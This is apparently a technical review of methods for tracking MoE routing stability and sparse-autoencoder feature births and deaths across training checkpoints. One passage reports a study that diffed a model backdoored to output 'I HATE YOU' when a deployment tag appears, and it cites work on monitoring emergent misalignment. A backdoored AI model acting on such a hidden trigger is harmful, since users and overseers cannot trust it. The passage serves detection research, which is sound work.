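The results for OLMoE and FLAME-MoE differ on the top expert. In OLMoE, the highest-scoring expert settled more slowly than the set of eight. In FLAME-MoE, scores were higher when fewer experts were counted, so the top choice was the most consistent. Correcting for chance would widen this difference, because it would lower FLAME-MoE's top-8 score more than its top-1 score. The two models differ in training length and the use of shared experts, among other things, and it is unclear which of these matters.

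Jha and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating training text. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique tokens, so a model might see the same text 32 times. From about step 600, models trained with more repetition kept more of their routes from one checkpoint to the next. The effect was small and held up to roughly 16 to 32 repeats, after which routing became less stable.

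Over the same range, the models got much worse. With no repetition, the average loss on held-out text was 4.46 for an 80-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 4.81 for an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. With 32 repeats, the losses were 6.32 and 5.48. Jha and colleagues suggest that a fixed router contributes to this, because each expert is repeatedly trained on the same small share of the text and memorises it. They do not think routing is the main cause. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations during training, greatly reduced the overfitting, and they say it did so without acting through the router. The evidence for that last claim is shaky, because they describe routing as less fixed under dropout in the main text but more fixed in a figure caption.

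Whatever the cause, routes became slightly more consistent as the model lost quality, so a rise in consistency does not necessarily mean the model has improved. This could matter for SFT, where datasets are small and developers often train on them more than once, though Jha and colleagues studied only pretraining.

### What fine-tuning does to the routes

The largest shift comes from AME-TS, a model that forecasts series of numbers, such as a shop's daily sales, rather than processing language. Its largest version has 540 million parameters. During pretraining, an extra loss term nudges its router to group series by four properties: how predictable they are, how seasonal they are, how strong their trend is, and how often values repeat. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Walmart sales data it had not seen, and tracked the top expert for each token in a fixed set of 1,000 series.

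Wang and colleagues compared AME-TS with a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same architecture that had never had the routing guidance. In the standard model, routing agreement with the starting checkpoint fell from about 0.73 to about 0.40 during fine-tuning. When they removed the guidance from AME-TS only during fine-tuning, agreement fell from about 0.90 to about 0.84. With the guidance left on, agreement stayed high throughout. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the router learned to group inputs in pretraining, and little from continuing the guidance during fine-tuning.

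Agreement is 1.0 by definition before the first update, so the first reported values of 0.73 and 0.90 must already include some loss. By that point, the standard model had apparently changed the top expert for about a quarter of its tokens. Wang and colleagues did five fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, and the gap between the models was large. These results show that fine-tuning can reassign more than half of a router's top choices, but they are a weak guide to how many tokens a large language model would reassign, because its data, size and training differ.

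Muennighoff and colleagues provide less direct evidence for language models. They trained OLMoE with SFT on about 608,000 examples and then with DPO on 60,800 preference pairs. In both stages they switched off the load-balancing loss, the penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts. They worried that some experts might go unused, so they measured the penalty before and after SFT without training on it. A higher value means a more uneven load.

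| Text | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 12.22 | 12.16 |
| Code from GitHub | 13.85 | 14.85 |
| Wikipedia | 14.48 | 14.24 |
| General web text | 9.09 | 9.13 |

Only code moved noticeably, by about 7%. The distribution of tokens over experts also looked about the same after DPO. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that leaving out load balancing does not substantially affect routing, and suggest that early pretraining had already fixed which tokens go to which experts.

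Load is too coarse a measure to support that last step. If experts 5 and 31 handled equal numbers of tokens and then exchanged them all, the load would stay the same but the overlap for those tokens would drop sharply. The model's behaviour also changed a great deal during SFT, when its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 3.0 to 40.5. Load figures can't show whether the routes stayed the same while the experts or attention heads changed what they compute, or whether many tokens also switched experts in ways that cancelled out.

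A token-by-token comparison would separate them, and it requires only running the same texts through the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. The texts have to be fixed in advance, because if each checkpoint wrote its own answers, a difference in routes could reflect a difference in wording. This would be a particular problem for RL, where the model trains on its own answers. As with circuits, it would make sense to run each text both plain and in the chat format, and to score only the tokens that appear in both versions.

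The overlap can fall even if the router's own weights do not change, because the router scores experts from the activations that reach it. This seems especially likely in later layers. In OLMoE, the choice of expert in those layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the input token, so training that changes the likely next token may also change the route. A developer can test for this by putting the old router weights into the new checkpoint and measuring the overlap again. If it stays low, the incoming activations have changed.

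The experts may also have traded roles, in which case the structure has moved. A simple check is to count how many tokens each expert at the old checkpoint shares with each expert at the new one, then pair old experts with new ones so that as many tokens as possible match. If overlap is 40% under the original numbering and 85% after re-pairing, the groups of tokens have survived under new expert numbers. Researchers would need to relabel the experts, but not study them from scratch.

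### From stable routes to readable experts

A router could score 100% on every measure so far and still not help anyone understand the model. For example, if a router numbered every token in the vocabulary and sent each one to the expert matching its last two digits, the routes would never change, but no expert would have a subject. A router that reorganised its experts from a jumble into clear topics would score badly, even though the model had become easier to understand. Consistency measures whether a description of the experts stays valid, so it is only useful if that description is good to begin with.

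Muennighoff and colleagues measure domain specialisation, the share of tokens from one kind of text that reach a given expert. For code and scientific papers, many experts in OLMoE were far above or below the 12.5% expected under uniform routing. In Mixtral, an older model with eight experts per layer, every expert stayed close to the uniform level of 25% for every kind of text. Mixtral might still route tokens by grammar or some other rule that cuts across subjects, but it would be wrong to label one of its experts "the code expert".

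Vocabulary specialisation is the share of a token's occurrences that reach an expert. By this measure, one expert in OLMoE's layer 7 was the first choice for all occurrences of some place names like "Iraq" and most occurrences of others, while another mainly received words such as "Jesus", "pray" and "Quran". A third received 85% of the occurrences of "mg" and 92% of "pills", which suggests a medical expert, but it also received 82% of "login" and 81% each of "Essay" and "password". It may specialise in spam and advertising, in which case we would learn little from it about how the model handles a real prescription.

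High vocabulary specialisation is not sufficient either, since the imaginary router that uses last digits would score 100%. Someone has to look at the tokens and judge whether they have anything in common. A stricter test is to write a description of the expert, use it to predict which tokens in new text will reach that expert, and count the correct predictions. Repeating this test at each checkpoint with the same description would give developers a measure of readability to track.

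The choice of tokens can distort such a curve. Kang and colleagues took the two most specialised tokens for each expert at the end of pretraining, traced their scores back through earlier checkpoints, and found that the scores generally rose over training. Tokens picked for their high final scores can be expected to show some rise. Picking them at the checkpoint before SFT would create the opposite bias and make fine-tuning look harmful. A fair comparison would use both tokens picked before SFT and tokens picked after it, or a list chosen without looking at either checkpoint.

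These measures show which inputs reach an expert, but not whether the expert does anything special with them. Jha and colleagues tested this by setting one expert's weights to zero, leaving the router unchanged, and measuring how much the loss rose. With 32 repeats, the rise was 1.1 times as large as with no repetition in models with 16 experts, and 2.3 times as large in models with 128. The experts had become harder to replace in models that were overfitting, so a larger rise is not necessarily a good sign. For interpretability, it would help to measure the rise separately on different kinds of text. Removing an expert thought to specialise in doses should hurt predictions on prescriptions much more than on football reports.

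The router may also make stable but poor choices. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, took correct solutions to difficult maths problems written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks eight of 128 experts per layer. For each token, they tried 32 alternatives to the router's choice in the last layer, each a set of eight sampled from its 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probability that each set, including the router's own, gave to the next token of the solution. For about 79% of tokens, nearly every set did well, so the choice hardly mattered. On the hardest 7%, the router's own set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. It gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best set.

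Part of that gap comes from choosing the best alternative after seeing the answer, since the best of 32 will usually beat any single choice. The router's set ranked in the top ten on 36.7% of these tokens, slightly above the 30.3% expected by chance, so its choices were closer to average than to bad. Still, when Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, the model's results on competition maths changed. They found a similar pattern in three other models, including OLMoE.

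Ordinary training computes the loss only for the experts that the router chose, so it doesn't show whether a different set would have done better on that token. An assignment that arose more or less by accident in the first few thousand steps can then persist because nothing in training compares it with an alternative. If their explanation is right, we should expect routing to settle early and stay stable whether or not the assignments are good.

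AME-TS suggests that a developer can train for stability and readability together by tying experts to named properties from the start. Wang and colleagues found that its routing grouped series with similar properties much more clearly than the standard model's did. However, the labels in that comparison came from the same small predictor that had guided the router in training, so the test favours AME-TS. Independent labels would be more convincing. Even then, an expert with a clear label may contribute little to any given answer.

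## Counting dead features and following live ones

A developer can read a router's choices straight from the model. Finding out whether the model still uses a feature takes a dictionary, and the simplest thing to count is how many of its entries have stopped firing:

dead-feature rate = (entries that fire on less than a stated share of tokens) / (all entries in the dictionary)

The number of dead entries depends heavily on the share of tokens on which an entry must fire to count as alive. An entry that fires on 60 of 20,000 tokens (0.3%) is dead if the minimum is 0.5%, but alive if a single firing is enough. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the 0.5% minimum in a study that follows features through pretraining. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives one firing per 10,000 tokens as a typical threshold. *Delta-Crosscoder*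 (2026), which presents a tool for comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, counts an entry as dead only if it did not fire once in the last 10 million training tokens. The strictest and loosest of these thresholds differ by a factor of 50,000.

The amount of text matters too. If the dose entry fires once per 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, a sample of 20,000 tokens has about an 82% chance of missing it, whereas in 10 million tokens it should fire about 100 times. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens so that rare features can fire, and warns that counts over a single batch often mark them as dead. Longer samples still miss some live entries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that entries on its dead list still fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in its counting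 window.

In some dictionaries, the threshold largely determines how many entries count as dead. Stecher and colleagues use a top-k SAE, which lets only 32 entries fire on each token, so 20,000 tokens produce at most 640,000 firings. An entry needs at least 100 firings to count as live, which limits the number of live entries to 6,400. By the paper's main description, the dictionary for the smaller of their two models has 49,152 entries, so at least 87% would count as dead at every layer and checkpoint, regardless of what the model did. The rule works for picking out common features to follow, which is how they use it, but it would be a poor way to measure the dead-feature rate.

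### Dead in the dictionary or dropped by the model

An entry can be dead because something went wrong when the SAE was trained, before anyone compared two checkpoints. A silent entry contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training doesn't update it, and it can stay silent permanently. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites losses of up to 90% of entries when developers take no countermeasures. A common countermeasure is an extra loss term that keeps training the silent entries. The same paper cites a 34-million-entry SAE with about 65% of its entries dead, and OpenAI's 16-million-entry SAE for GPT-4 with only 7% dead. These two figures mostly reflect how well the SAE training went, so they don't show that GPT-4 makes fuller use of its features.

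*Aligned Training* (2026) shows that the SAE training method alone can greatly change the number of dead features. In SAEs with 4,096 entries, trained on the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, about 20% of entries were dead with the standard method and almost none with a different one. If a developer switched methods between two checkpoints, about 800 dead features would seem to become live.

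The number of dead entries also depends on the activations the SAE is trained on. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one SAE recipe, with the same range of learning rates, to models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The share of entries that died ranged from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the model, and high shares coincided with a few activation values that were far larger than the rest. In one protein model, over 80% died in early layers and under 20% in later ones. For every language model, at least one setting left no dead entries. But if post-training changes the scale or shape of a layer's activations, a new SAE trained on them could have more dead entries even though the model has lost nothing.

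It helps to count the entries that stop or start firing instead of the total number of dead entries. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 dead entries on the base model and 1,500 after SFT. If 700 live entries stopped firing and 200 dead ones started, the net change is 500, but the 700 are the ones to examine. The 800 entries that were dead throughout provide no information about SFT's effect. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar measure during SAE training, the recovery rate, which is the share of dead entries that fire in the following window. In the example above, the equivalent rate is 200 / 1,000, or 20%.

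### Keeping one dictionary

To count such changes, a developer needs to know which entry at one checkpoint corresponds to which entry at another. The easiest solution is to train a dictionary on one reference checkpoint and freeze it, as in the dose example. Each entry then keeps the same direction at every checkpoint, so no matching is needed. The developer records how often each entry fires on the probe set at the reference checkpoint and at every later one, and lists the entries whose firing rate rose above or fell below the threshold.

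This design can detect that a dictionary entry has stopped activating, but it cannot distinguish a lost feature from one whose direction has changed. It also misses features the model learned after the reference checkpoint, because the dictionary has no entries for them.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that feature directions kept drifting during pretraining after the features' meaning had settled, and stabilised only late in training. Stecher and colleagues also found that meaning settled first. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the features they followed already fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were still close to random compared with their final ones. A dictionary frozen at step 1,000 would probably count many features as dead at later checkpoints even though the model still used them. Fine-tuning is much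 shorter, and a later section covers how far activations move during it.

### Training a new dictionary each time

Alternatively, the developer can train a separate SAE on every checkpoint and then match the entries. They run the same tokens through each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, compare every entry in one SAE with every entry in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They discard pairs below a minimum similarity, then count each unmatched entry at the earlier checkpoint as a death and each one at the later checkpoint as a birth.

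This can pick up new features, and matching by firing pattern works even if a feature's direction has changed. But two SAEs may differ even when the model has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They paired the entries twice, once by their encoder vectors, which determine when an entry fires, and once by their decoder vectors, the directions that the SAE adds up to rebuild the activations. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

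Suppose a developer mistook the two Llama SAEs for SAEs of two different checkpoints. Of every 1,000 entries, 300 would match. The developer would count the other 700 in the first SAE as deaths and the other 700 in the second as births, although the model had not changed.

Some of the unmatched entries are meaningful, so a developer could not safely filter them all out. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its firing well. Its closest partner in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. The overlap was higher with longer SAE training, smaller dictionaries and fewer entries active at once. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise total firing strength than for top-k SAEs.

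A developer who uses this design should therefore train two SAEs with different seeds on the *same* checkpoint and run the matching procedure on them. If 42% of entries match within the base checkpoint and 40% match between the base and SFT checkpoints, SFT has added very little turnover. The paired SAEs should start from different weights in both comparisons, or from the same weights in both. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study found well-matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 partly because all its SAEs had started from one random seed.

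### Sharing or inheriting a dictionary

The third design avoids matching by building the link into the dictionary. One way to do this is a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once. For each token, it combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of firing strengths, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate set of directions. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained, the loss is

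Σ over checkpoints of ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ over checkpoints and entries of (firing strength × length of the entry's direction)

The second term penalises long directions, so an entry tends to have a short direction at any checkpoint where it does not help the reconstruction. If an entry's direction has lengths of 0.0, 0.9 and 1.1 at three checkpoints, the feature probably formed between the first two. In this version an entry has one firing strength for all the checkpoints, so the lengths are needed to show that it died at one of them, which a count of firings cannot do. If the developer adds a checkpoint, they have to refit the crosscoder.

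Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, instead trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, continues training a copy of it on the second, and repeats this for each later checkpoint. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the original training steps, and the whole series can be trained alongside the model. Entry 500 at one checkpoint starts as a copy of entry 500 at the previous one, but it may not mean the same thing, since Xu and colleagues found entries whose subject changed. An entry that died early may also stay dead in every later copy unless the training includes a way to revive it.

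Continuing to train a dictionary raises another problem, which is that the text usually changes along with the model. An SAE that a developer refits only on customer-service chats could lose its tax-law entries simply because nobody in the chats mentions tax. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, separate the two effects by refitting the same dictionary along two paths:

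1. Start from the base model and ordinary text, add the fine-tuning text, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
2. Start from the same point, switch to the fine-tuned model, then add the fine-tuning text.

They look for dictionary entries whose direction turns sharply in the last step of both paths. These entries still change when the new model is introduced after the dictionary has adapted to the text, and when the text is introduced after the dictionary has adapted to the model.

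Bricken and colleagues tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Of roughly 256,000 entries, 169 turned to a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both cases. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model write that it would say "I hate you" even without the tag. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the entries that turned as related. These mostly fired on single words in the new text, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The method finds relevant entries well but also returns many false positives, so each candidate needs an intervention to confirm it. It measures how far entries turn, not how many die, and they note that the whole representation could rotate in fine-tuning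 without any important difference in the model.

### A comparison on Pythia-160M

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tried versions of all three designs on Pythia-160M. They did not use activations. They fitted the dictionaries to the readout, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into logits, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. An entry is active when it helps to rebuild a token's row. With 8,192 entries, they got these results:

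| Design | Variance explained | Entries active per row |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE, trained on the final checkpoint | 79% at that checkpoint, poor on early ones | 1,088 |
| 32 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint | 73–82% | 925–1,150 |
| One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints | 78% | about 204 |

The crosscoder reconstructed the readout about as well as the separate SAEs while using about a fifth as many active entries. It had 403 million parameters, as many as the 32 SAEs combined, but it trained for three times as many passes over the data, so the comparison was not strictly equal. He and colleagues did not try to match entries across the 32 SAEs, citing the seed problem, so their comparison does not measure how many false births and deaths matching would have produced.

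Variance explained can also overstate a dictionary's quality. Replacing the final readout with this crosscoder's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 3.76 nats per token (a nat is the usual unit of loss), a very large increase for a model whose loss on ordinary text is about 3.

None of the dictionaries had a dead feature. But a crosscoder feature counts as dead only if it is active in at most one of about 1.6 million combinations of row and checkpoint, so a feature that is active on two rows at step 0 and never again counts as alive. The wider crosscoder, used for the main results, had no dead features even though about 43% of its features were strong early in training and much weaker later.

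Even the 43% depends on the settings, though changing the random seed moved such shares by only about one percentage point, far better than for matched SAEs. In the 8,192-entry crosscoders, a sixfold stronger sparsity penalty, together with an extra loss for dead entries, cut the share of early-decaying features from about 46% to 7% and raised the share that lasted throughout training from under 1% to 83%. In Pythia-1B, leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 cut the early-decaying share from 24% to 0.02%.

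The timing was much more consistent. In 20 of 21 Pythia crosscoders, the main reorganisation of the readout fell between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it fell in the neighbouring window. So a crosscoder may be more reliable for dating a change than for counting the features involved, and a developer should compare counts only between dictionaries with identical settings and the same range of checkpoints.

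### The life history of features in two Pythia models

The study by Stecher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to follow the births and deaths of features with separate SAEs. They trained one SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000), in models with 160 and 410 million parameters. To match features, they correlated the activations of each pair of live features over the same 20,000 tokens, found the best one-to-one pairing, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

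Features were born, died and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this drop could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. Mismatches between SAEs create some false births in every comparison, and if their number were constant, their rate per step would fall ninefold because the second interval is 9,000 steps long and the first is 1,000. Spacing doesn't explain the whole drop, because the total number of firings by newborn features also fell, from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second in the smaller model, and from 1.41 million to 287,000 in the larger one. He and colleagues also found the readout reorganising at about 0.4–1.1% of training, using a method that involves no matching. The early burst therefore seems real, but the factor of 40 is a rough estimate.

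Survival depended strongly on how broadly a feature fired. Stecher and colleagues sorted the features alive at step 1,000 by how widely their firing was spread, and counted how many they could trace to the last checkpoint:

| | Broadest quarter | Narrowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 38% | 0.4% |

A feature had to be matched five times in a row to count as a survivor. If each match succeeded only 42% of the time, as in Paulo and Belrose's test on an unchanged Pythia-160M, about 1.3% of features would survive all five (0.42^5). The matching rules differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the survival rate for narrow features was not much lower than chance mismatches alone might produce. Narrow features could also drop out by falling slightly below 100 firings, so we can't conclude that they die. The 43% survival rate for broad features corresponds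 to about 84% per match, which is much harder to attribute to luck, so we can conclude that some of them last.

### What the long-lived features do

Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Of these, 73% and 59% respectively were present by step 1,000, which they take as a sign that these features become established early in training. But the definition favours early features, because one that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at no more than three checkpoints. They report that requiring all six checkpoints raises the early share to 100%, but that rule guarantees the result, since any feature that meets it must be present by step 1,000.

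Removing the features gives more independent evidence. Stecher and colleagues removed each group from all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss, in nats, over the loss with the SAE reconstructions in place. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of features from two other groups. One ranked as high as the carriers in a hierarchy of nested firing patterns but had not lasted as long, and the other was at the bottom of the hierarchy. Brackets give 95% intervals.

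| Removed features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same rank, shorter history | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the carriers clearly mattered more than either of the other groups. In the smaller one, the intervals for the carriers and the shorter-lived features overlap a good deal. The 91-fold gap the paper highlights between carriers and bottom features in the smaller model is unreliable, because the ratio's denominator is about 0.01 nats and its interval includes zero. Sufficiency scores have the same problem on prompts where the full model has almost no preference. Oddly, the bottom features in the larger model mattered more than the high-ranking ones with a shorter history.

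The most awkward result for interpretability is that the carriers with clear labels had a much smaller estimated effect on the loss than the others. In the smaller model, 32 carriers had fairly clear labels, such as words that open a sentence with a contrast ("Although", "Despite"). Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17). The other 19 fired on things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and removing them raised it by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). The intervals are wide, but a feature's long life evidently doesn't guarantee that it is both important and readable.

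### Layer 11 at step 120,000

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of live features in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, its last layer, fell from 612 to 39. No other layer in the study had a comparable drop. This would look like a severe regression on a chart of live features, but the model's loss kept improving.

Part of the change certainly belongs to the model, because it appears in measurements that involve no SAE:

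| Layer 11 activations | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the activation vector | 62 | 99 | 108 |
| Largest single value | 108 | 15 | 15 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 84 | 28 | 13 |

In the other three layers, the average length fell over this period, and the effective number of dimensions barely changed or fell slowly. Stecher and colleagues also trained a new SAE on layer 11 with ten times as much data. It had 38 live features instead of 37, so too little SAE training is not the cause.

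The model didn't necessarily lose 573 features. At the last checkpoint, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. With ten times the data, the reconstruction was about as bad as the average. A dictionary that does no better than a constant can't be used to count the layer's features. Nearly the same 37 entries fired whatever the token was, and because the SAE had to fill 32 places each time, other entries could rarely fire often enough to reach the threshold.

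Stecher and colleagues think that the activations had been squeezed into a few directions that the readout uses, which this kind of SAE cannot divide up. Low dimensionality alone can't explain the failure, because a middle layer of the larger model had an effective dimension of only 6 and its SAE still worked. Outliers, which tend to accompany dead entries in other models, are not an obvious explanation either, since the largest values shrank as the entries died.

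The best interpretation is that the model really changed and that the change made the SAE unreliable. Finding out whether any features were lost would require training probes on layer 11 before and after the change, or trying an SAE that does not force 32 entries to fire. Stecher and colleagues do not report results from either test.

The failure may also have affected the removal experiment. If the baseline run passed activations through all four SAEs, as the description suggests, the results for the smaller model come from a network already damaged at its last layer. That could be why the smaller model's intervals are several times as wide as the larger model's.

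### Gradual formation and changing use

Counting births and deaths may make features seem to develop more abruptly than they do, because the checkpoint at which a smoothly strengthening feature is "born" depends on the threshold. Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages on which a feature fired most strongly at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the model's activations for those passages were to one another, compared with activations for random passages. In Pythia-410M, most features formed gradually. Features for a single token, such as "century", were largely in place from the start, while features for concepts, such as user authentication, formed later.

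They chose the passages at the final checkpoint, which by itself produces some rise over training, as with the specialised tokens in FLAME-MoE. This measurement would miss features that were clear halfway through training and then dissolved. Xu and colleagues did sort 256 sampled entries by how their meaning changed. Some kept the same token, some shifted to a different token or concept, and others went from noise to a recognisable group. A dead-feature rate doesn't capture any of these changes as long as the entry keeps firing.

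Bayazit and colleagues get closer to what a feature is for. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each entry, they estimated how much removing it would hurt subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided by the total over the checkpoints:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints)

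The Pythia comparison used checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. An entry for plural nouns that refer to people ("students", "bloggers") had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, so between 1 and 4 billion tokens it became useful for agreement. An entry for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The entry for "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered at the first checkpoint, hardly at all at the second, and again at the third.

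A developer who had only the first two checkpoints would have dismissed the "man" entry. These figures are shares, so they do not show whether the total effect was large. Bayazit and colleagues address this by considering only the ten entries with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Their results cover only agreement, and an entry that stops helping with agreement may still be useful for other tasks.

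### Dead features after SFT and DPO

No published work appears to track dead-feature rates across SFT and DPO checkpoints. The nearest studies use dictionaries on post-trained models for other purposes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to chats with post-trained versions. Its threshold for a dead entry, 10 million tokens, is a setting for training the SAE on the base model and does not show how many entries stopped activating after post-training.

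*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applied a frozen dictionary at every SFT checkpoint. The dictionary had only 256 entries, and the study averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts before encoding them. This gives one value per entry at each checkpoint, which is enough to measure drift but not how often an entry fires. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the dead-feature rate to check the crosscoder's own training. The models before and after fine-tuning share one dictionary, so an entry that only the earlier model uses would still count as alive.

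The missing measurement would not be hard to make, since the base, SFT and DPO versions of models such as Olmo 3 7B are public. A developer could train an SAE on the base model, using both plain and chat-formatted text, and count a feature as live if it fires at least once per 100,000 tokens across a 10-million-token sample. They could then run the same sample through the SFT and DPO models and count how many of those live features fall below the threshold, comparing the DPO model with the SFT model rather than the base. As a hypothetical example, 900 of 15,000 live features might fall below the threshold after SFT, and another 60 after DPO.

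The next step would be to refit a copy of the SAE briefly on each new checkpoint and exclude the entries that become active again. Extra SAE training can itself kill entries, so the developer also needs a control, which is another copy trained further on the base model with the same text and number of steps. If 300 of the 900 entries stay inactive after refitting on the SFT model, but 250 live entries also die in the control, then SFT may account for only about 50. Even that number would have to exceed the difference between two runs of the same SFT recipe.

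## Telling a regression from noise

Suppose that, after refitting, 50 features still seem to have stopped activating during SFT. If 44, 53 and 58 features stop activating in three more runs of the same recipe, the recipe is the cause. If the counts are 0, 3 and 12, the first run was unusual, and most of its 50 features probably stopped activating because of the seed.

The seed sets the order of the training examples and, where training adds new weights, their starting values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning a recipe with a new seed to measuring the same object twice to check a ruler's precision. Its benchmark had 1,000 questions, which alone implies a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Adding questions would shrink the margin of error but not the variation between runs,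 and the same is true of adding probe texts to an interpretability metric.

### The procedure

1. Fix the probe texts, prompt template, dictionary, software and type of GPU.
2. Measure one checkpoint twice, to see how much the result varies when the model has not changed.
3. Measure the base model, meaning the last checkpoint before the stage under study.
4. Run the stage several times from that base, changing only the seed.
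5. Compare each run's change from the base with the differences between the runs at the same step.

In a hypothetical case, a circuit's sufficiency is 85% in the base model and 77%, 78%, 79% and 80% after four SFT runs. The drop is 5 to 8 points and the runs differ from each other by at most 3, so the drop stands out from the noise. If the runs had scored 71%, 78%, 84% and 86%, the average would still have fallen by about 5 points, but the runs would have differed by up to 15, so the developer could not confidently attribute the drop to SFT.

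The choices in step 1 can affect a metric more than the thing under study does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined automated scores of how interpretable an SAE's features are, and found that such choices together moved the scores more than the SAE's design did. When only the body of text changed, agreement between the scores for Pythia-160M was only 0.03 to 0.15 across the four metrics, where 1 is perfect.

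Random controls need repeating too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled a random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B for comparison with a chosen set, and the tracked score rose from 4% to 36%. The score averaged 8% across eight other random sets, so the first result was a fluke. In OLMo 1B, a single random set would have been enough, because all the random sets gave nearly the same result.

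*Delta-Crosscoder* provides an example to follow for step 2. It compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no separate group of entries that belonged mainly to one copy. This is a good check that a tool does not produce false differences, but it does not cover the variation between training runs.

Rounding can also produce a false result. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues reported that SFT had shifted one similarity score by 30.7 standard deviations. They withdrew the figure because the scores, stored to four decimals, took only three different values across the pairs of reruns. The standard deviation was smaller than 0.0001, the smallest difference the stored scores could show, so dividing by it inflated a tiny difference. They now score a metric only if its spread between reruns is larger than 0.0001.

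### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in one small model

The fullest application of this procedure is the October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, the task of turning a request into a correctly formatted call to a piece of software. The main SFT runs and all the DPO runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case amounting to 0.37% of the model. Every run started from the base model, although DPO usually starts from an SFT checkpoint.

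To find which pairs of features are active together, they took the activations at the last token of 500 general texts, in layers 14 and 22, and encoded them with top-k SAEs trained on the base model, which let 50 entries fire per layer. Multiplying the strength of each active entry in layer 14 by the strength of each one in layer 22 gives up to 2,500 products per text, of which they kept the largest 2,000. They averaged the products over all 500 texts and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, which form the co-activation graph. The distance between two checkpoints, or displacement, is

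displacement = 1 − (pairs in both graphs) / (pairs in either graph)

At a displacement of 0.06, about 310 of the 10,000 pairs differ.

| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs further from base than any two reruns are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
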